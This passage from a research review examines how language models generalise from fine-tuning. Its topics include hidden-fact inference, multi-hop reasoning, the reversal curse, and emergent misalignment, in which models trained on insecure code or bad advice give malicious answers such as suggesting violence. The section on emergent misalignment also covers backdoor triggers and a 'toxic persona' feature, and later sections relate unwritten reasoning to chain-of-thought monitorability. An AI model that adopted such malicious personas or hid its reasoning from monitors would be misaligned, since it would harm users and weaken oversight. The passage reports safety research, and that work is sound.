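The documents about Pangolin stated what the chatbot does. But a collection of texts can imply a fact that no single text states, so researchers train models on examples alone and test whether they infer the rule or trait behind them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. The model has to combine evidence from many training documents, then use the conclusion to answer a different kind of question.

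### Five hidden facts

In one task, a name such as "City 50337" stands for Paris. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, each giving the distance or compass direction between the hidden city and a known one. A single distance can't fix a point on a globe, though three exact distances usually can. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. When asked which city "City 50337" was, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. When asked about the city's local food, with alternatives from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent.

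The table lists all five tasks.

| Task | What each training example gives | What the model has to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction from a known city | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | In 22 of 24 models, the answers revealed whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
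| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | 43% probability on a correct definition |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct values |

A model might answer correctly without having inferred anything, because x + 14 is a plausible guess for any simple function. For most questions, the baseline was therefore how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different function name. Choosing at random among the 19 functions would give a baseline of about 5 per cent, and the actual figure was 3 per cent. When the model had to pick a description of the function from a list, it scored 74 per cent against a baseline of 20 per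 cent. The mixture task was harder partly because it had no names to which the model could attach what it learned.

On every task, putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning, and it essentially failed for locations, coins and parity. Most of the inference therefore seems to happen during training, as in the experiments on ordering by Shaki and colleagues. The models probably do not recall the examples and work out the answer when asked. However, fine-tuning used thousands of examples, and the models could not write out their reasoning in either test.

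### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. On coins, mixtures and parity, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from using what the examples implied rather than from fitting them more closely. The abstraction view predicts this. The researchers had chosen the training settings using GPT-3.5, so those settings should not have favoured GPT-4.

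This still compares only two models of undisclosed size, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that the models may also differ in architecture and fine-tuning method. GPT-4 may also be better at the final questions for other reasons, such as knowing more about local food. The only open model in the study was Llama 3, which gave similar results on parity.

### From insecure code to general malice

Training examples can also imply something about whoever wrote them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected for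 their interesting answers, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. None of the examples describes the assistant as malicious, but malice would explain all of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found it was stronger after training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

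Emergent misalignment does not require a very large model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that it occurs across model families and sizes. It is less clear whether the effect grows with model size.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored in two training runs. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

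| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3 Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The correlation between size and the average difference was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, because only models above it showed the effect in both runs. But the average difference was larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (1.53) than in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen (1.12), and one 20-billion-parameter model moved almost one point in the opposite direction. The correlation depends mainly on four models, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. The size used for GPT-4o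 comes from an outside estimate.

After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became significantly less aligned, and the correlation between this decline and model size rose to 0.90. Broad change seems to occur at every size and to be stronger in larger models, at least with this dataset. However, many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, subjects close to the training data. On TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, only seven of the 12 models got worse, though the decline again correlated with size (0.72).

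### Models below 70 billion parameters

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight open models after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a shift of 0 means no change and 1 means that the behaviour always occurs.

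| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

There is no clear trend with model size. Tripling the parameters of Gemma 3 had almost no effect, and the larger Qwen3 shifted slightly less than the smaller one. The differences between model families are much bigger, though some have mundane explanations. Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

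These results do not contradict the trend that Schreiber and Goldstein found, because that trend came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters and the largest model here has 70 billion. Insecure code is also a weak trigger for malicious answers. Averaged over the eight models, it produced none on the eight questions from the original study, although other datasets produced many.

A larger model could also change more broadly just because it learns the narrow behaviour better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or flattering advice in one domain, using many different training settings. They compared the rate p of that behaviour in the training domain with its rate q in another domain and found that approximately

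Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For each pair of domains, α and β were roughly the same across families and sizes. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time will give unsafe DIY advice 31 per cent of the time. If the first rate rises to 84 per cent, the second rises to 58 per cent. The second model behaves worse on DIY, but its concept of unsafe advice need not be any more general.

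The line did not fit every model. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. Nobody has tested whether models above 200 billion parameters follow the same lines. If they do, the trend in the insecure-code experiment reflects how thoroughly the models learned. Steeper slopes in these larger models would support the abstraction view.

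### Old bird names and sports teams

Narrow training can also change traits unrelated to malice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to answer with outdated names for birds. The models then behaved in other ways as if they were living in the 19th century. The training examples contain no dates, but a 19th-century speaker would use such names.

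In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such datasets. They found 6,575 that looked fairly ordinary but induced one of eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each dataset. Overall, 72 per cent of the datasets significantly increased the behaviour in all five models, as did 85 per cent of those that induced the 19th-century persona.

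Small models can therefore generalise in this way. The effect also did not become more common with size. 82 per cent of the datasets produced it in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with more than 90 per cent in Llama models with one and three billion parameters. But Ye and colleagues had selected the datasets for their effect on a small model, so they would have missed any that work only on large ones. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

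Models do not pick up every trait people would associate with their training examples. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 examples each. One learned to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and the other teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative on nine political questions fixed in advance.

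Both copies instead moved away from the original model's answers in mostly the same way, with no clear partisan direction. Both became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Terry suggests that the training may have simply taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

This was a single experiment on one model size, but it fits the training-data view. Thousands of distances rule out almost every city except Paris, whereas a hundred favourite teams are compatible with any politics. Inferring that the speaker is conservative does little to improve a model's predictions if a preference for Southern teams predicts the answers just as well.

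### Fine-tuning as a steering vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what changes inside a model when it learns a hidden fact or trait. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the city and function tasks, and on a set of choices in which the model always took the risky option or always the safe one, with neither option labelled as risky or safe. After training the model on these choices, they tested whether it described itself as risk-taking or cautious.

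They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small adapter alongside them. If x is the input to part of a layer, the adapter adds the vector BAx to the output, where A and B are two narrow matrices. This vector could be different for every token. To check, the researchers compared the vectors for 20 tokens from a training example with those for 20 tokens from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the vectors lay along almost the same line. The adapter had therefore learned to add something close to a fixed steering vector.

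The researchers then replaced the adapter with its own average vector. On a function task, the model could still describe the function, though less reliably. They also trained steering vectors directly, without an adapter, and these matched or outperformed the adapter on the risk, city and function tasks. For the cities and functions, they added the vector only at the code name, in effect giving the name a meaning. The vector from the cautious model pointed towards words such as "cautious", and towards Chinese and Russian words for reduction.

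Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the model already represents the relevant concept and that many of its circuits use this representation. In their account, fine-tuning finds a vector that activates the concept because this helps with the training examples, and everything else that depends on the concept changes too.

OpenAI's results on GPT-4o support this proposal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from ordinary pre-training text, so its features reflected concepts the model had before any harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious responses, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

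Fine-tuning need not find one particular existing direction that stands for London, however, since several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues also computed the most obvious candidate for a city's vector, the difference between the activations for its real name and its code name. The trained vectors hardly resembled it, and vectors from different training runs had low similarity to each other. In one task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger was present, but failed to report that it had such a trigger.

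### One mechanism for inference and hallucination

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalization or Hallucination?* how a model comes to link two facts. Suppose a model is trained on the facts that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. If it concludes that Raul speaks French, it has generalised sensibly. But if the data had instead paired living in Paris with programming in Java, the same step would lead it to claim, without good reason, that Raul uses Java.

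The experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each dataset paired five facts with five consequences, and the models saw the consequences for only 20 per cent of the people. For real pairs of city and language, the correct answer for the remaining people had an average rank between 0 and 0.13, where 0 is the top. For four kinds of invented pairing, such as sports with music, the average ranks were worse, but 17 of the 20 were below 2, the average for a random guess among the five possible consequences. The models therefore learned arbitrary associations too, though less reliably than real ones.

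The theory concerns a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head, linear attention and a separate coordinate for every token. It first assumes that the model always pays equal attention to the person and the relation, such as "lives in" or "speaks". The score of an answer a for person s and relation r is then

W(a, s) + W(a, r), with W = W_O W_Vᵀ

W_O and W_V are the output and value matrices, which determine what the attention head contributes to the prediction. Training can adjust them separately, as in real transformers, or adjust their product W as one matrix, a common simplification in theoretical work. If their inner dimension is large enough, both versions can represent the same functions.

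Suppose there are at least two pairs of facts and consequences. For each pair, training gives both the fact and the consequence for m_train people, and only the fact for m_test people. The theorem applies to gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate, provided that the training loss falls below 1 at some point and that the two matrices have enough inner dimensions for the best solution. The two versions then tend towards solutions of different problems. Both make W as small as possible while keeping each correct training answer at least one point ahead of every alternative, but they measure its size differently:

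- With separate matrices, the measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The best solution then puts the unseen consequence ahead of every other answer by at least min(√(m_train/m_test), 1), given some further regularity conditions.
- With a single matrix, the measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The correct consequence then has a lead of exactly zero over the other consequences, so the model can only guess.

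A two-by-two matrix shows why the choice of norm matters. Its rows stand for Paris and French, and its columns for Alice and Raul. Training fixes three entries at 1 and leaves x, the entry for Raul and French, free. The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so nothing links Raul to French. The squared nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which is smallest at x = 1, so Raul's column matches Alice's.

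In an experiment with 80 people, one in four had both facts in the training data, so the guaranteed lead was √(1/3), or about 0.58. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing consequences. Huang and colleagues also proved that, if training starts from a particular symmetric state, the single-matrix version fails even when it can learn where to attend. They did not prove that separate matrices succeed in that setting. Even with fixed attention, the theorem only guarantees that training with separate matrices approaches a point that meets the standard conditions for an optimum, and that point may not be the best solution.

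Once the network has enough inner dimensions, its size does not affect the guaranteed lead, which depends on the proportion of people with both facts. So in this simple setting, the training data determine how well the model generalises. The theorem applies equally to true and spurious associations, so a larger model that generalises more broadly from its training does not necessarily have better concepts.

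### How the generality of a direction limits the spread

If fine-tuning adds a fixed vector v to the activations, we can estimate how far its effect will spread. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour's log-odds with respect to the activation on a given prompt. For small changes, the vector raises the log-odds by about g·v. Suppose v = (2, 0), and g is (1, 0) for medical questions, (0.8, 0.6) for financial ones and (0, 1) for code. The vector then raises the log-odds by 2, 1.6 and 0 respectively. Doubling v doubles the first two effects but leaves the third at zero. If v represents a more general concept, the training will affect more kinds of prompt. The direction of v limits how large the effect on other prompts can be relative to the effect on the training prompts, while the strength of the training sets the absolute size.

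*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models were more malicious on prompts whose activations in the original model had been closer to those of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between this distance and malice was −0.73, though grouping the prompts and choosing the best layer probably made it look stronger. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

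The directions were less general than earlier work had suggested. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, whereas removing a shared direction would have made it less misaligned. Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, which cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. These results favour the surface-form view, since the format of the examples affected both the direction and how far the misalignment spread. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to the length of the training responses.

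Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread less when they fine-tuned only the last three layers than when they fine-tuned only the first three. Adding steering vectors at different depths of Qwen2.5 14B did not reproduce this difference, so fine-tuning must change more than adding a fixed vector does.

Researchers have hardly tested, across model sizes, the link between how general a direction is and how widely the effects of training spread. Wang, Engels and colleagues used one model with 12 billion parameters, OpenAI's study of features used GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues used models with 14 to 32 billion parameters but did not isolate the effect of size. The truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in Llama 2 suggest a possible test. Directions learned from number comparisons had more effect on Spanish vocabulary in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion-parameter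 one. If a direction's generality limits the spread, training both models to get number comparisons wrong should damage the larger model's Spanish more.

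## Whether larger models can chain and reverse trained facts

If a concept has one representation that the whole network can use, a model should be able to use what it has learned about the concept wherever the concept comes up. A model that knows who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother was should be able to name the mother of the song's singer. It should also be able to use a fact in both directions, so that after learning who composed a piece, it can name the composer when given the piece and the piece when given the composer.

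Researchers call chaining facts "latent multi-hop reasoning" if the model combines them without writing any intermediate step. Each hop is one lookup of a fact.

### How a network could chain two facts

Completing the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" involves two facts, who sings "Superstition" and who that singer's mother is. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. In the simplest account, earlier layers turn "the singer of 'Superstition'" into a representation of Stevie Wonder, and later layers use that representation to look up his mother.

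The order matters because information passes through the layers only once before the model answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) considers a network that identifies the bridge entity in layer 20 but stores the fact about it in layer 10. By the time the network identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder, the activations have already passed the layer that could supply his mother's name. The same model could answer a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother, because his name would enter at the first layer. Writing down the intermediate answer also helps, because the name becomes a new token that is processed from the first layer.

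If each fact were stored at one random depth, half of all pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone would leave two-step accuracy at about 50 per cent. With two copies of each fact at random depths, the chain would break only if both copies of the fact needed second were in earlier layers than both copies of the fact needed first. This would happen one time in six, so accuracy would rise to 83 per cent. A larger network has room for more copies and usually has more layers, so it could chain more facts even if its concepts were no more general.

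*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether real networks process the steps of a multi-step query in successive layers.

### Identifying the singer and finding the mother

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts covering 52 kinds of fact pair.

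To test whether a model identifies the singer, they took its activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the model's own output layer to it, which gives a probability for every token. They then checked whether the probability of "Stevie" was higher than when the prompt named "Thriller", which Michael Jackson sang. A model that ignored the description would pass half the time by chance. A model could also beat chance just by associating the title with Stevie Wonder, so a harder version of the test kept the title and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

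To test whether the model uses the singer's identity, the researchers shifted the activation slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of "Stevie". If the model goes on to look up Stevie Wonder's mother, its predictions should become more like those for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity as

consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities of the next token after the two-step and the direct prompt. H is the cross-entropy, which is high when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly. Chance is again 0.5. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

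| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the singer, compared with another song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Identifies the singer, compared with another relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Uses the singer's identity | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The largest model was better at identifying the bridge entity, even when the song title stayed the same. This supports the abstraction view, because a description and a name led to the same representation more often. But the largest model was no better at using that representation. In the comparison with another song, the number of fact-pair types with a pass rate above 0.8 for identifying the bridge entity rose from 18 to 34. The number for using it fell from 10 to 5.

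The test of use records only whether the predictions moved in the right direction, not how far, and it changes one layer at a time. A larger model may look up the mother by several routes at once, in which case a small change to one of them would have little effect. Yang and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a possible lower bound. The result still agrees with earlier behavioural work by Press and colleagues, in which performance on single-fact questions improved faster with model size than the ability to combine the facts.

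### Questions without shortcuts

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without chaining two facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because the country often appears near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out such shortcuts. They removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded questions that a model still answered correctly with the name left out, and scored the model only on those for which it could supply each fact separately.

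Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 8.4 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 7.6 per cent. GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent when it could write out its steps. The models' average score was about three times as high on similar questions without these precautions, so much of the apparent chaining in earlier tests may have come from shortcuts.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in questions about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 per cent and GPT-4o 84.5 per cent. They scored only 6.7 and 5.7 per cent when it was a year. The overall averages are low mainly because years were the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions.

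Yang and colleagues suggest that models may have seen facts about countries together more often during training. The training-data view predicts such a difference. In Mistral 7B, the bridge entity was also easier to recover from the activations when it was a country, so when the bridge entity is a year, models may often fail because they never work out the year.

Larger models did better in all four model families compared, but not by much. On questions where both models in a pair knew the separate facts, GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Size helped far more when the models could write out their steps.

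Even a fairly small model can sometimes chain facts that never appeared together in its training data. OLMo 7B's training data are public, so researchers could check this directly. At some point in training, OLMo could recall both facts needed for each of 110 usable two-step questions, and it answered 13 of these questions correctly. In 12 of those cases, it learned the separate facts first.

### Chaining invented facts

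Invented facts remove shortcuts more thoroughly. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, they also trained the models to answer the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both with and without written steps. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

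Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. The two open models assigned the right city hardly more probability than a random city from the test set. GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 8B, although it is presumably much larger.

The wrong layer order cannot fully explain the failure, because it should still have left about half the pairs usable. Balesni and colleagues also tried to impose the right order in Llama by training the first 12 layers on the marriages and the next 12 on the birthplaces, but accuracy stayed at chance. In another attempt, they rewarded the network for representing the spouse midway through its computation. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

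The results changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Over 17 datasets of this kind, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It got about 20 per cent of the two-step questions right, compared with the 64 per cent or so expected if it always combined the facts it recalled. No document could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so the correct answers are good evidence that the model can chain facts, although it failed to do so about two thirds of the time when it could recall both.

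Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two representations of the bridge entity, which is Hay in this example. Learning that Russ is married to Hay creates a representation suited to producing the word "Hay". Learning where Hay was born creates a lookup that takes "Hay" as input. Nothing in training forces the output representation to work as an input. This is close to what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured representation, in which a network holds one concept in disconnected pieces.

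The mismatch does not by itself explain why a real fact helps, and Balesni and colleagues leave that question open. Pretraining may have already connected the different uses of "Scala". Fine-tuning would then only have to link the invented person to an existing concept, much as a single steering vector gave a code name the meaning of a city in the experiments by Wang, Engels and colleagues. The model has no such concept for Hay, because it only ever learns two facts about her. If so, the amount of training data about an entity matters more than the number of parameters.

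Models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts share a document, the model may simply learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also attributes the failure to layers using different representation formats. It reports that a looped architecture, which runs the same layers more than once, lets models chain two facts robustly. A loop would also solve the problem of order, because a fact in layer 10 becomes available again on the next pass.

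### Natural facts in newer models

Newer models chain natural facts much more often than GPT-4 did. One set of test questions includes "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Released | Two steps | Three steps |
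|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

Forgetting individual facts would probably not produce such a steep decline. If a model recalled each fact 90 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would correctly answer 81 per cent of two-step questions (0.9²) and 73 per cent of three-step questions (0.9³). Gemini's accuracy, however, fell by almost half between two steps and three.

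Models seem to be worse at using facts one after another than at recalling several at once. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86 per cent when adding two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but 7 per cent when naming the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 and 36 per cent on the same two tasks. A model can recall both numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can recall the element.

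Opus 4 and Gemini got their best results with filler tokens, which are extra tokens that carry no information about the question. Here the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The model runs each filler token through all its layers, and the final token can use the results through attention. This lets the model do more computation in parallel before it answers, but it does not allow a longer chain of steps because the network is no deeper.

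On two-step questions, filler raised accuracy from 17 to 31 per cent in Opus 4 and from 46 to 60 per cent in Gemini. On three-step questions, it raised Opus 4's accuracy only from 5 to 7 per cent but Gemini's from 18 to 34 per cent. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Neither method supplies any facts, so a model that scores poorly when asked only once and without filler may still know the facts and be able to combine them.

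The scores for Gemini are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The test supplied the start of the answer and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface showing it, which would make the scores too high. The unusual format could also have made them too low.

These results do not isolate the effect of size either, because the developers have not published the models' sizes. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. The choice of facts also mattered, as Opus 4's two-step accuracy rose from 31 to 52 per cent on a selection of better-known facts, while Gemini's fell from 60 to 53 per cent.

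Chaining is easier when the model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its parameters. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated the material, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. Small models struggle even with the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 per cent on such two-step questions, where chance is 33 per cent, while those with 1.3 and 3 billion stayed near chance. These transformers all learned from the same collection of web text, so the difference is probably due to size, although the largest also had more layers.

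More recently, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base model, the version before post-training, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

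Developers can lower perplexity with more parameters, more text or better text, so these findings are evidence for an effect of scale rather than of size alone. They also cover reasoning in general, not just the chaining of facts. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture also helped. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which uses its layers more than once and should make it easier to chain facts. If the report is right, some of the progress in the newest models may come from this design.

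### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to use a single fact when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on invented facts stated in one order, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece. The models could name the piece when asked about the person, but when asked who had composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

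Balesni and colleagues point to evidence that the failure extends beyond fine-tuning to models pretrained on natural text and on large synthetic datasets. The natural-text evidence comes from Grosse and colleagues, who found that a training sentence had much less influence when it gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem partly to the training objective. With next-token prediction, training on "A is B" directly raises P(B | A), the probability of B after A, while the reverse question depends on P(A | B). Probability theory connects the two through Bayes' rule:

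P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B)

If the composer's name and the title of the piece are equally common, a model that gives the title a probability of 90 per cent after the name should also give the name a probability of 90 per cent after the title. But a network can compute the two predictions with different parameters, and training on one order directly corrects only one of them. Adding parameters does not provide a training signal for the other, which is consistent with the lack of improvement with size. Supporters of the abstraction view would have to expect larger networks to share parameters between the two directions without being trained to do so.

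Training on texts that state facts in both orders gives a model the signal it needs to recall them in either order, and a different training objective can do the same. Masked training, for example, hides words anywhere in a sentence and teaches the model to predict them from the words on both sides. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two forms of masked training on four tests of reversal. They found that success depended on whether training had explicitly required the model to predict the entity that comes first in the original statement.

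They then examined whether the successful models had merged the two directions into one representation of the fact, and found little evidence that they had. Distances between activations and linear probes suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries, though the probes could have missed a shared nonlinear representation. If the entries are separate, even a model that answers correctly in both directions has learned two associations rather than one general fact, as the surface-form view predicts.

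## Size or training data as the cause

Most comparisons between small and large models so far cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data, because the two usually change together. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, but the one-billion-parameter version on only 2 trillion. The gap in mathematics performance between languages was much narrower in the larger version, and either the extra parameters or the extra training data could have narrowed it.

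### What changes along with size

The table shows what differs between the models in three common kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Size | Training tokens | Type of data | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data size ladder, such as Pythia | Varies | Same | Same | None |
| Commercial model family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Presumably varies, but unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Probably varies |
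| Model generations, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Presumably varies, but unpublished | Probably varies | Probably varies | Varies |

Even comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data is an imperfect test of the effect of size. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 25 for the largest (12 billion). The largest could probably have learned much more from further training, so the comparison may understate the effect of size. Larger models also usually have more layers and wider layers, which could matter for different reasons. For example, more layers help with chaining facts, and wider layers reduce interference between concepts.

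Comparisons across model families have all these problems at once. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models followed the rules of invented languages when a prompt described the rules without examples. One rule was to pair each verb with an irrelevant second verb marked with the ending "-qw". In an exploratory analysis, the overall score correlated at 0.71 with whether a model had been fine-tuned, and equally strongly with whether it could write out its reasoning before answering. The score's correlation with the number of parameters was −0.46.

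These correlations are weak evidence that training matters more than size, because the analysis had only five entries and correlations of this strength can easily arise by chance among so few. The negative correlation also depends partly on an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4o. Zimmerman and colleagues warn that they did not choose the models for a controlled comparison of scale. The rules were in the prompt, so the study did not test out-of-context generalisation, and it did not examine how varied the training data were.

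Two of the five entries were the same Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off, so they had the same size and training. On the hardest rule, the model's median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 with reasoning on. The next best entry, GPT-4o, scored 0.06, and Qwen without reasoning scored no higher. If only the larger models in a study used reasoning, a difference like this could easily look like an effect of size.

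### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

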